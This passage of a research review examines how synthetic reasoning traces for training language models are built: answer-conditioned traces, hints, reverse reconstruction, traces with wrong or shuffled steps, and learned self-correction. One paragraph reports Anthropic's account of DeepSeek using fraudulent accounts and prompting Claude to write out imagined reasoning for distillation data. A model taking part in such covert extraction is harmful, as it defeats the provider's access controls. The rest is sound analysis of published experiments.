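$$I(a;z\mid x)\;\le\; I(a;S\mid x)+I(a;z\mid x,S)$$

For a plan of fixed length, the first part is at most three bits per line for the choice among eight tags, plus whatever the descriptions reveal. Six lines of tags could carry 18 bits, enough to identify one answer among 262,144. The second part has no useful limit because the answer is still in the prompt. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their measurements rather than the bound as evidence that the method works.

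A stricter test would hide the answer once the skeleton was finished, but the researchers didn't run it. They did swap the visible answer for another and measure how much the trace changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the change in content words was 0.903 with the neutral prompt and 0.856 with a skeleton. Even with a skeleton, the specific answer still strongly influenced what the model wrote.

### What students learned from skeleton-guided traces

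For the training experiments, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote reasoning for 100,000 chat requests. Peng and colleagues also tested a distilled version of their method, in which they first fine-tuned this model on examples of good skeletons and traces. The table gives Qwen3-8B's scores after training. ArenaHard uses a model to judge replies to difficult requests, and MultiChallenge tests multi-turn conversations.

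| Training traces | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Neutral prompt | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Stronger suppression | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Distilled skeleton | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Of the four kinds of training traces in the table, distilled skeletons gave the highest score on every test, though the untrained model did better than all four on GPQA-Diamond and AIME. Distilled skeletons were also the best training data for three other student models wherever Peng and colleagues tested them. Suppression slightly improved single replies but made longer conversations worse.

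The AIME results call for more caution. Ordinary answer-conditioned traces cut the score from 70.0% to 33.3%, and the distilled skeletons recovered about 30% of that loss. The training questions were general chat, so the fall combines the effects of rationalisation and a change of subject, though Peng and colleagues present it as striking evidence that rationalised traces teach harmful habits. The traces may also have been too short. Those in the anchoring tests averaged roughly 350 tokens, and a student that learned to reason so briefly would do badly on competition maths whether or not the teacher had seen the answer. The study gives no AIME score for a student trained on blind traces for the same requests, which would have separated these causes. The comparison between methods is fairer because all the trained students used the same kind of questions, although the 11-point advantage of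 distilled skeletons over the neutral prompt amounts to about three of the 30 problems.

Peng and colleagues included blind traces in a smaller experiment, which used 16,000 requests and was scored on ArenaHard. The teacher produced the best-of-three traces by answering each request three times without seeing the reference response and picking its best attempt.

| Training traces | Qwen3-Max-Preview | Kimi 2.5 |
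|---|---|---|
| Blind, one attempt | 45.2 | 37.8 |
| Blind, best of three | 46.7 | 39.2 |
| Neutral prompt, answer shown | 44.0 | 35.4 |
| Skeleton first | 48.2 | 39.6 |
| Distilled skeleton | 55.1 | 44.0 |

Showing the answer with no safeguard was slightly worse than not showing it. Prompted skeletons beat best-of-three by 1.5 points with one teacher and 0.4 with the other, which may be noise. The distilled version led by much more, but not necessarily because it rationalised less. Reverse traces end in responses that the developers had already polished, whereas a blind trace presumably ends in whatever response the teacher reached. Peng and colleagues also trained the skeleton teacher on reasoning written by Qwen3-Max, whose skill may have carried over.

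One result does suggest that planning matters. When the model interleaved the plan with the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's ArenaHard score fell from 59.5 to 52.2, close to the 50.8 for ordinary traces. Puzzlingly, the distilled method's training formulas include the answer among the student's inputs. If the formulas are accurate, the student also learns with information that it won't have at test time.

### Giving the teacher only part of the answer

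For problems that the teacher can't solve, a developer can reveal just enough to get it moving again. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, divide the work between two models. One writes the trace and never sees the reference solution. The other, a tutor, has the solution but writes only hints:

1. The tutor splits the reference solution into substeps.
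2. The writer attempts the problem. If the tutor accepts the solution, the trace goes into the dataset.
3. Otherwise, the tutor finds the last paragraph that made useful progress, and a program deletes everything after it.
4. The tutor writes a hint for the next missing substep, rephrases it in the writer's style and adds it to the trace. The writer continues from there.

Hints have five levels. For the pens question, a level 0 hint might only set the goal of finding what £4 buys. A level 2 hint would suggest dividing the pens into groups of three, and a level 4 hint would carry out the division. The level rises when the writer stalls and falls when it makes progress. Early in the project, the writer often ignored hints, starting its next paragraph with "Wait" or "But" and returning to its old approach. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore block such words for 200 tokens after each hint.

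The method produced 2,130 accepted traces from 2,500 competition problems, and 1,362 of those traces contained hints. A four-billion-parameter student trained on the writer's unedited traces scored 60.6% on three years of AIME problems. Training on only the 768 unedited traces that had succeeded gave 59.9%, while training on the hinted set, with defective traces removed, gave 64.4%. On olympiad proofs, the average mark rose from 0.97 to 1.15 out of 7. These gains are modest, but they come from problems that a final-answer filter would have discarded.

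The hints remain detectable in the data. Under the writer's base model, hinted traces had 9.9 high-entropy tokens per thousand, compared with 1.0 in unedited traces. Mahdavi and colleagues also recorded every hint, which let them identify 238 traces with repeated top-level hints and no progress. Removing these traces left the scores almost unchanged, at 64.2% on AIME and 1.14 on proofs.

Partial hints can still leak the answer. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) used a model to rewrite correct solutions without their final answers. A text search still found the answer in 19 of 600 rewritten solutions to AIME problems and in 158 of 1,760 for HLE, a collection of very difficult questions. Some of these matches may be harmless, since the same number can also occur in the working. But a text search can't detect a solution that stops one obvious step short of the answer.

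When a question has few possible answers, even a vague hint can give away the right one. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a model sees another model's wrong reasoning and the right answer, then writes a hint of one to three sentences. For questions about whether a sentence about sport is plausible, the prompt allows only neutral background and bans words like "plausible". But if the model receiving the hint can see its first answer to a yes-or-no question, it can infer from getting a hint at all that the other answer is right.

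### Testing whether a trace makes sense without the answer

Another approach lets the teacher see everything and penalises steps that would be implausible to someone who had seen only the question. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, train a teacher by RL to explain solutions that it has been given. Leaving out terms that penalise the worst individual tokens, the reward is

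$$r=\ell_s(a\mid x,z)\;-\;\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_T(z\mid x,a)\,\|\,p_s(z\mid x)\big)$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher, $p_s$ is a student model, $\ell_s$ is the student's average log-probability for the solution, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart their next-token predictions are. The first term rewards explanations that lead the student to the solution. By itself, it would also reward a teacher for repeating the solution. The second term penalises that, because a student that has seen only the question would be unlikely to write the solution at that point. It resembles trajectory anchoring but compares the predictions themselves, so it would notice a switch from a confident 72 to a confident 24.

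A seven-billion-parameter teacher that had seen the solutions wrote explanations for about 17,000 problems. A student of the same size trained on them averaged 49.5% across three maths and science tests, compared with 46.6% after training on tidied-up traces from the far larger DeepSeek-R1. With a 32-billion-parameter student, the scores were 73.2% and 71.5%. The teachers differ in more than their access to the answer, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm showing the answer does, but it does show that traces from a teacher that saw the solution can be good training data.

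Much of the benefit may be available without RL. Before that stage, Cetin and colleagues had the teacher write 16 explanations per problem and ranked them by the same reward. Training on the top-ranked ones gave 90% of the gain from the R1 traces. Zhou and colleagues use a related correction during training, giving each hinted trace the weight

$$\rho=\left(\frac{p(z\mid x)}{q(z\mid x,a)}\right)^{1/|z|}\times\;\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x,z)$$

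where $q$ is the writer that sees the answer, $p$ is the model that doesn't, and $|z|$ is the length of the trace. If hiding the answer halves the typical probability of a token, the weight halves too.

Entropy alone is a weaker filter, because a high-entropy token may be either a real choice between approaches or a leap that makes sense only to a writer who knows the answer. *EntroCoT* (2026) describes a way to filter out traces that reach the right answer through wrong steps. It uses entropy to decide where to split each trace, then samples continuations to check whether successive segments make the model more likely to reach the right answer. A stronger model can rewrite a failed trace from the faulty segment onwards. The filter isn't designed to detect rationalisation, and a trace that opens with the correct answer might well pass, since continuations would succeed from the first segment.

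### Working backwards from a finished response

The methods above try to limit what a trace gives away about the answer. Wang, Que and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, deliberately search for the trace that makes a good response most predictable:

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\; \mathrm{PPL}(a\mid x,z)$$

A model drafts a plan for an existing story or essay (the response), then proposes more detailed versions of one segment at a time while it can see the response. The search keeps whichever version gives the response the lowest perplexity (PPL), which is lower when a model can predict the text more easily. The prompts discourage copying and encourage phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait".

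Wang and colleagues minimise the perplexity of the response. For a given response, this raises probabilistic anchoring, which is roughly what Peng and colleagues try to reduce. Both groups report better students, probably because a useful plan and a disguised copy of the response both make the response easier to predict, and neither measure can distinguish them. Wang and colleagues rely on the prompt to prevent copying.

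They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 20,000 of these traces together with existing maths, code and science data. It averaged 71.8 across the six areas of WritingBench, a writing test judged by a model. A version trained on the first-draft plans instead of the refined ones scored 68.0, but the search also made traces longer, so the gain may not come only from better plans. A version trained without any of the new data scored 62.7, but it also lacked the stories and essays themselves. No version was trained on the stories and essays without the reasoning, so the value of the reconstructed reasoning remains uncertain. *Understanding by Reconstruction* (2026) extends the idea to whole software repositories, working back from finished code to the planning, file edits and tool use that might have produced it.

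Companies apparently use reconstruction too. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using fraudulent accounts to collect training data from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), one of the three, DeepSeek, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Anthropic attributes more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek but doesn't specify how many used this technique or whether the data improved a model.

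## Does an edited trace have to be correct, or only have the right shape?

Several studies suggest that much of the filtering and repair of wrong traces is unnecessary, because students mainly learn the form of the reasoning (its checks, changes of approach and the way one step leads to the next). Answer-conditioned traces can harm a student even when they are correct. If students mainly learn form, incorrect traces should also be able to help.

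These studies use "incorrect" for at least three different faults, which the pens question can illustrate:

- **A wrong final answer after mostly sound steps:** "18 ÷ 3 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 26."
- **Unsound steps:** "The square root of 4 is 2, and 18 × 2 = 36."
- **Steps in an illogical order:** "So 6 × 4 = 24. Wait, £4 buys three pens, not one. 18 ÷ 3 = 6."

The boldest claims for form rest mostly on traces with wrong final answers, which are the mildest of the three.

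### Wrong examples before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of the same size, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, on Countdown with identical RL. Both started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already showed four behaviours more often than Llama: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target.

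To test whether these behaviours caused the difference, the researchers briefly trained the models with SFT before RL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the traces. The prompts asked for all four behaviours, for backtracking alone, or for backtracking with one of the others, and banned the rest. Each dataset had only 1,000 training examples. After this priming, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen's performance. When the traces contained all four behaviours, RL strengthened backtracking and verification while the other two faded.

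Two control datasets tested whether longer output alone would help Llama. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other filled it with placeholder tokens to the same length as the real traces. With either control, Llama finished at about 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming.

Another version of the four-behaviour dataset contained only traces that failed to solve their problem. Llama did just as well after training on these, so Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the behaviours matter more than correct solutions.

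The result is limited by the kind of error in the traces and by when the models were compared. A failed Countdown trace probably contains many true statements, such as "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high", and goes wrong mainly by never reaching the target. The researchers also compared the models after RL, which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, apart from a small bonus for format. If Llama had learned to settle for wrong answers, the 250 steps of RL could have removed that habit. The experiment therefore supports using wrong traces as a starting point for RL, but not as a substitute for correct ones when SFT is the only training.

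In a further experiment with more varied text, the researchers had Qwen-2.5-32B sort documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, by whether they showed the four behaviours. The model then rewrote both groups as questions, thoughts and answers, giving 8.3 million tokens of each. Llama matched Qwen after further pretraining on the set with the behaviours and then RL, but improved little when the set without them was used instead. That second set is a better control than placeholder tokens because it also contains real mathematics.

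However, the rewriting prompts differed, and the one for the behaviour-rich set explicitly required the behaviours, so the rewriter may have added some that weren't in the web pages. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about web text but stronger evidence that an editor can insert useful behaviours.

### Damaging the content or the order

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared several kinds of damage to reasoning traces. They took 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and made altered copies. For the wrong-answer condition, they instead used the same number of traces that had reached wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each version using only SFT. The scores are averages over four maths tests.

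| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2 |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 50% of digits randomised | 64.2 |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0 |
| All digits randomised | 2.7 |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final write-up | 49.5 |
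| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5 |

The published average for the untrained model is 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2. Using 54.2, wrong answers reduce the gain from training by about a quarter. The smaller differences in the table are unreliable because one test has only 30 problems and another only 40. For example, removing 20% of the "wait" sentences gave a lower score (62.3) than removing all of them.

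Li and colleagues conclude that a trace's structure matters far more than its content. Their results support this when the damage is severe, but shuffling a third of the steps did about as much harm as wrong answers did.

Random digits produce statements such as "1 + 1 = 3", but the errors largely cancel out, so this result is less surprising than it looks. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the original still appears about 37% of the time and each alternative only 7%. A student that learns these frequencies will still rank the right digit first. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the training text contains no arithmetic to learn, which fits the sudden collapse. A teacher's real mistakes, however, tend to repeat, so a student could learn them as rules.

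The students trained on disordered steps learned the style of individual steps without the connections between them. After training on fully shuffled traces, over 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Students trained on steps from other problems wrote "Case 2" without a "Case 1".

Structure, as Li and colleagues use the term, therefore includes whether a step follows from earlier ones, which most people would consider part of being correct. Their results are poor evidence that a trace only needs to look like reasoning.

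Experiments with small models trained from scratch allow exact checks of every step. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a model trained on traces with 10% shuffling never wrote a valid trace, yet it solved 83.9% of problems somewhat longer than those in training, compared with 83.3% for a model trained on clean traces. With 30% shuffling, the score fell to 43.5%.

In the same study, models trained on unrelated traces averaged 82% on familiar problems, but their accuracy fell steeply as the number of operations grew. They solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only about 20% of those with fifteen. On still longer problems, they did little better than a program that always answers zero. The unrelated traces seem to have been enough only for problems the model could solve without useful written steps.

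*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, 2025), by contrast, found that models trained on unrelated traces performed about as well as those trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. The choice of task may explain the disagreement. Both results come from models trained from scratch, which have no existing skills for a trace to bring out, so neither transfers easily to fine-tuning a large language model.

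### Large sets of wrong answers

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of training on wrong answers, in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They sampled 16 attempts at each of 3,000 maths problems from Qwen3-4B, which produced 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained models from three families on either the correct or the incorrect traces, using SFT alone. On maths tests, the models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

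These students even improved on the problems in the training set. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on them, reaching 34.6%. Every answer it had trained on was wrong, so it hadn't just memorised them. Training on correct traces instead raised its score to 36.4%.

But the two sets don't contain the same mix of problems. A problem that the teacher solves 15 times out of 16 contributes 15 traces to the correct set and one to the incorrect set. The incorrect set therefore has a larger share of hard problems, which are more useful for training, and this may hide some of the harm from wrong answers.

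Yu and colleagues also found that wrong traces help when correct ones are scarce. Adding 2,560 wrong traces to 512 correct ones raised a small model's average from 20.4% to 26.4%, although training on the larger set also took about six times as many steps. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) reports a similar advantage for unfiltered data. Training on all 1,000 traces gave 50.0% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the 421 that reached a correct answer. Filtering removed more than half the data, including many of the longest traces, so the two training sets differed in more than correctness.

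*Shape of Thought* also compared the wrong traces with correct solutions written by people. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote both the right and wrong traces, and smaller students trained on them by SFT. On GSM8K, an eight-billion-parameter Llama student scored 39% after training on human solutions, 59% after wrong traces and 58% after right ones. On MATH-500, a two-billion-parameter Gemma student scored 17% after human solutions, 19% after wrong traces and 23% after right ones. Each score is the best from any point in training, so all of them are probably somewhat inflated.

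The result was very different on the game Countdown, where students trained on wrong traces scored 16–21% and those trained on correct ones scored 34–38%. Gandhi and colleagues found no such gap on the same game, but they tested their models after RL. The most likely explanation is that training on wrong traces lowers scores and RL can close the gap, although the two studies also used different models and traces.

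The wrong-answer traces in *Shape of Thought* were often nearly right. The researchers read ten traces from each group by hand. Six of the Gemma teacher's wrong-answer traces had only minor problems, and four of its right-answer traces had flawed reasoning. One of these double-counted the ways to choose four school courses but still reached the correct total of 9. These proportions are rough because the sample is small, but filtering by final answer evidently separates good reasoning from bad quite poorly.

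To find out how students cope with truly unsound steps, the researchers asked the teacher for completely flawed solutions. One problem states that 24 lemons make 32 gallons of lemonade and asks how many make 4 gallons. The flawed solution multiplies by the square root of 24, divides by the cube root of 4, and arrives at 9.26 instead of 3. As the share of such traces rose, the two-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 fell steadily:

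| Share of completely flawed traces | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

The student had scored 12% before any training, so a dataset made up entirely of unsound reasoning left it worse than it started.

### Does familiar wording explain it?

*Shape of Thought* attributes part of the advantage of model-written traces to their familiar wording. At the start of training, the Gemma student's loss was 0.86 on human solutions and about 0.57 on the teacher's traces, whether the traces were correct or not.

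They tested the idea by having the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the mathematics. This raised the two-billion-parameter student's score from 17% to 20% and a nine-billion-parameter student's from 30% to 37%. The larger student scored only 34% when trained on the teacher's own correct traces. Paraphrasing also helped on a test of short Python programs.

Familiarity may explain only part of the improvement. Paraphrasing lowered the text's perplexity from 3.996 to 3.873, a small change for such a gain. Unlike the human version, the paraphrase in the published example also states the formula for a circle's area and ends with the answer in the format the prompt requires. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra step or the clearer ending.

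Familiar wording also can't make up for bad reasoning. The completely flawed traces had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the correct ones, but produced by far the worst student. Familiarity helps explain why a model's traces can work better than a person's, but not why correct traces work better than flawed ones.

### Natural traces and scripted ones

Adding checks and backtracking to a trace imitates models that write them unprompted. *Style over Substance* (Lippmann and Yang, 2025) tested how well this imitation works, using two datasets. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the traces in one. GPT-4o wrote those in the other, following a template with four stages (framing the problem, exploring, verifying and drawing the work together) and a list of phrases to mark each change of direction, such as "Wait" and "What if". Each dataset had 18,242 traces with correct answers. The table shows MATH-500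 scores after SFT.

| Training data | Llama 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| Questions and answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |
| R1's traces | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| Templated traces | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Templated traces with false answers | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |

The templated traces gave most of the benefit that R1's did, even though GPT-4o was much weaker at math. But the experiment didn't include GPT-4o traces written without the template. Ordinary step-by-step solutions might have helped too, so we can't attribute the whole gain to style.

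The researchers made the false answers in the last row by leaving the body of each trace alone and attaching a different answer from GPT-4o-mini. This is another form of the answer swap in the pens table, where sound steps precede a conclusion that contradicts them. The two smaller students lost 14 to 16 points, much more than the students of Yu and colleagues lost when trained on traces whose own reasoning led to a wrong answer. The studies aren't directly comparable, but a trace that contradicts its own answer may well be worse than one that is consistently mistaken.

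*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about scripted traces. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct built each solution from a set of actions: clarify the problem, set a subgoal, carry out a step, reflect, or answer. The stronger o1-mini wrote the reflections. The paper compared these traces with natural long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Each set had about 200,000 samples and went through the same final-answer filter, so wrong answers can't explain the difference.

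After SFT, an 8B Llama model scored 48.2% on MATH-500 with the scripted traces and 54.1% with the natural ones. That gap is close to the ones Lippmann and Yang found, though the two papers have opposite emphases. The gap was much larger outside mathematics, where the model scored 18.1% with the scripted traces and 32.0% with the natural ones on a sample of MMLU-Pro.

Yeo and colleagues then trained both students with the same RL, and the gap widened on all four tests, including from 5.9 to 7.0 points on MATH-500 and from 0.8 to 4.2 on TheoremQA, which tests applying theorems. The scripted traces may have taught poorer reasoning, leaving RL less to amplify.

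The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scripting, because QwQ was also the better reasoner. A fairer test would use the same model for both sets, with the script in one and without it in the other.

### Which fault, and tested when

| Experiment | Fault in the traces | Tested after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | Wrong final answers | SFT and RL | No visible loss |
| Yu and colleagues | Wrong final answers | SFT | Small loss |
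| *Shape of Thought*, Countdown | Wrong final answers | SFT | Loss of 16 to 20 points |
| Lippmann and Yang | False answers after sound steps | SFT | Loss of 3 to 16 points |
| Li and colleagues | Random digits | SFT | Small loss until all are random |
| *Shape of Thought*, MATH-500 | Completely unsound steps | SFT | Worse than no training |
| Li and colleagues | All steps shuffled or replaced | SFT | Most or all of the gain lost |
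| Yeo and colleagues | None, but scripted | SFT, then RL | A loss that RL widens |

None of these experiments trained a student on completely unsound steps and then applied RL, and *Shape of Thought* leaves RL to future work. So far, the finding that RL undoes the harm from wrong examples applies only to traces whose steps were probably mostly sound.

### Correct traces in an unhelpful form

Form can also matter when every trace is correct. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) compared R1's traces with verifiably correct traces generated by an algorithm. The algorithm's traces were the worst training data in the comparison, worse than even summaries and explanations of R1's reasoning.

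The 2026 blog post *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt* describes a small experiment that held the teacher and the problems constant. Its author read a weak model's mistakes on GSM8K, such as reversing "more than" and "less than", and asked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model for traces that would address them. The prompts specified four styles, and a filter kept only traces with correct answers. The table gives accuracy for student models of three sizes.

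| Style of trace | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.3 | 74.0 | not given |
| Plain step-by-step solution | 49.7 | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Numbered steps, with restatements and a final check | 47.3 | 87.7 | 90.3 |
| Careful prose | 45.7 | 81.3 | 87.7 |
| Strict schema of labelled facts and calculations | 33.3 | 70.0 | 81.3 |

The numbered style was slightly worse than plain solutions for the smallest student and slightly better for the two larger ones. The author suggests that a small model uses too much of its capacity to learn an unfamiliar format. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of two points could easily be noise.

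The failure of the strict schema is harder to dismiss. Training on it produced no measurable improvement in the smallest student and made the 3B student worse, even though the schema's training loss was among the lowest of the four. A student can predict the label F2 after a line labelled F1 without doing any mathematics, so the loss can fall while the student learns little more than the layout.

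## Do students learn to correct themselves, or only to sound as if they do?

A student trained on traces full of checks and changes of approach will write such steps too. Higher accuracy after this training doesn't show that the steps help, because the same data may have improved the student's first attempts.

A learned correction has to pass two tests. The first is that it turns wrong answers into right ones more often than the reverse. Suppose a student gets a share $a$ of its first answers right, then rescues a share $r$ of the wrong ones and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Its accuracy changes by

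$$(1-a)\,r \;-\; a\,s$$

A student that starts at 80% therefore gains only if $r$ is more than four times $s$.

The second test is whether accuracy falls when someone removes the correction. It is needed because a student may have learned to make mistakes in order to fix them. On the pens question, it might write 72 and then correct it to 24 every time, which counts as a rescue even though it could perhaps have written 24 straight away.

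### A case where corrections seem to work

The best evidence that training data can teach correction comes from Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained language models from scratch on word problems generated by a program, so they knew where every error was. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studio, and asks for one of them. The arithmetic is easy, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on, such as writing "the total cost is" before finding how many groups of three there are in 18 pens.

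In their retry data, the program inserts a false start of this kind with probability $p$ at each step, followed by a token that means "go back". It may do this more than once before giving the correct step, so each step has $p/(1-p)$ false starts on average, or one at the highest rate, $p=0.5$.

The table shows accuracy on one hard test set. Its problems need 23 operations, while those in training needed at most 15.

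| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Error-free solutions | 78 |
| Error-free solutions, with an error detector at test time | 80 |
| Retry data, $p=0.2$ | 92 |
| Retry data, $p=0.5$ | 94 |
| Retry data, $p=0.5$, false starts masked | 95 |
| Fake errors taken from later steps, $p=0.2$ | 91 |
| Fake errors taken from later steps, $p=0.5$ | 61 |
| Error-free, then light fine-tuning on retry data, $p=0.2$ (best setting) | 79 |
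| Error-free, then full fine-tuning on retry data, $p=0.2$ | 88 |

The models trained from scratch all saw the same number of tokens. Those trained on retry data therefore saw fewer problems, but they still did better.

The detector in the second row is a simple probe of the model's internal state. Even when the model has trained only on correct solutions, the probe predicts with 99% accuracy whether a quantity is ready to be calculated. When it detects an error, the model returns to the end of the previous sentence and samples again, up to ten times per solution. This added only two points. One reason may be that the probe detects only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually makes, presumably because the model makes them when its internal state is misleading.

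The student made far fewer errors than its training data contained. At $p=0.2$, a student that copied the frequencies in its data would make about three false starts in a twelve-step solution, but the trained student averaged fewer than 0.3 per problem. This is because the correct step is the most likely continuation. Even at $p=0.5$, a correct step is usually more likely than any particular wrong one because the errors are spread over many options, as with the randomised digits in the previous section. Masking made little difference for the same reason, but it could still matter for an error that recurs in the same form, such as treating £4 as the price of one pen throughout a dataset.

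Real solutions rarely come with labelled errors, so Ye and colleagues also tried faking them. They took a quantity from a later step of the solution, inserted it too early and followed it with the "go back" token. This method requires no understanding of the problem, and at low rates it worked nearly as well as real errors. At $p=0.5$ it did serious damage with or without masking, so the main cause is probably not that the student imitates the errors. Some of the fake errors are valid steps in a different order, and a student that sees "go back" after valid steps often enough may learn to abandon good work.

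The light fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. It barely helped at its best setting, and with the fewest added parameters it cut accuracy to 63% without masking and 74% with it. So the finding that masking is unnecessary applies to training from scratch, not to fine-tuning, where developers usually introduce edited traces. Full fine-tuning worked, but it used as much data as the original training. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model needs little change to detect an error, but must revise the internal computation that produced the error to correct it.

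These results don't settle whether the student passes the second test. With $p=0.2$, it solved about 14 more problems per hundred than the error-free model. Fewer than 0.3 retries per problem could account for this entire gain if most retries corrected a solution that would otherwise have failed. The training could also have improved the student's first choice of step. Blocking the "go back" token at test time would distinguish these explanations.

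### Planted errors and the student's own

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, using three existing models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A fifth of the training traces contained one to four planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers masked the errors but not the corrections.

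Each test cut a trace off immediately after its first error and had the student continue it. Some errors came from the program that had planted errors in the training data, and the others were natural errors made by a copy of the same model trained on clean traces. On Sudoku, the Qwen student recognised 94% of planted errors and 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, the Gemma student recognised 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The Qwen student recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, and it sometimes announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. Overall accuracy rose by about ten points for two of the students on Sudoku and hardly at all elsewhere.

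Wu and colleagues found that their program could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural multiplication errors exactly, so unrealistic errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation. They conclude that where an error appears also matters. A program can plant a wrong sum where the student would easily have got it right. This fits the earlier suggestion that students learn to doubt steps they find unlikely, since they rarely find their own mistakes unlikely.

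The realism check covered only multiplication, so the largest drop, on Sudoku, may partly reflect poorly chosen errors. Even in multiplication, the results seemed to depend on how well the program's errors matched the model's own. The program assigned 70% of the Qwen model's natural errors a probability above 15%, compared with only 30% of the Gemma model's, and the Qwen student was much better at recognising natural errors.

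Training changes the student, so errors from a real model can also stop matching the student's own errors. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an experiment in which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer MATH problems and then revise its answers without being told whether they were right. They then trained copies of the model by SFT on different selections of its own revisions. The last two columns of the table show percentages of all problems.

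| Revisions in the training data | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept right | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Wrong answers paired with separate right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same pairs, plus right answers paired with right ones | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

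The student didn't learn to fix many more wrong answers from any of the datasets. From the better ones it mainly learned to leave right answers alone, and from the last one it learned only that. The second row shows a risk of inserting corrections. If every doubt in the training data uncovers a real error, the student may learn that reviewing an answer means changing it.

Kumar and colleagues also found that, during training, the student steadily improved at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model but got worse at correcting its own attempts. A developer who tested the student only on the fixed set would have concluded that it was learning to correct itself.

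They addressed this with RL on the student's own attempts. The first stage rewarded better second attempts while keeping the first ones close to the original model's. The second stage rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for improving between them. The net effect of revision rose by 15.6 points, from a loss of 11.2 to a gain of about 4.4. This passes the first test, though the gain is modest.

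*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) is more favourable to SFT. It measures a "blind spot", the extent to which a model corrects errors in someone else's text but not the same errors in its own. Fine-tuning on traces with errors and corrections reduced the blind spot by 76%, and corrections learned outside maths carried over to maths. But the benchmark plants the errors in the model's output. Wu and colleagues' student models were also good at correcting planted errors, so this result doesn't show that a student will notice mistakes it makes naturally.

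### Checks that confirm the first answer

Reasoning models often keep checking an answer after they reach it. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks, and used a language model to find every line that proposed a final answer. They call the text between two successive proposals a reflection.

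More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first proposed answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

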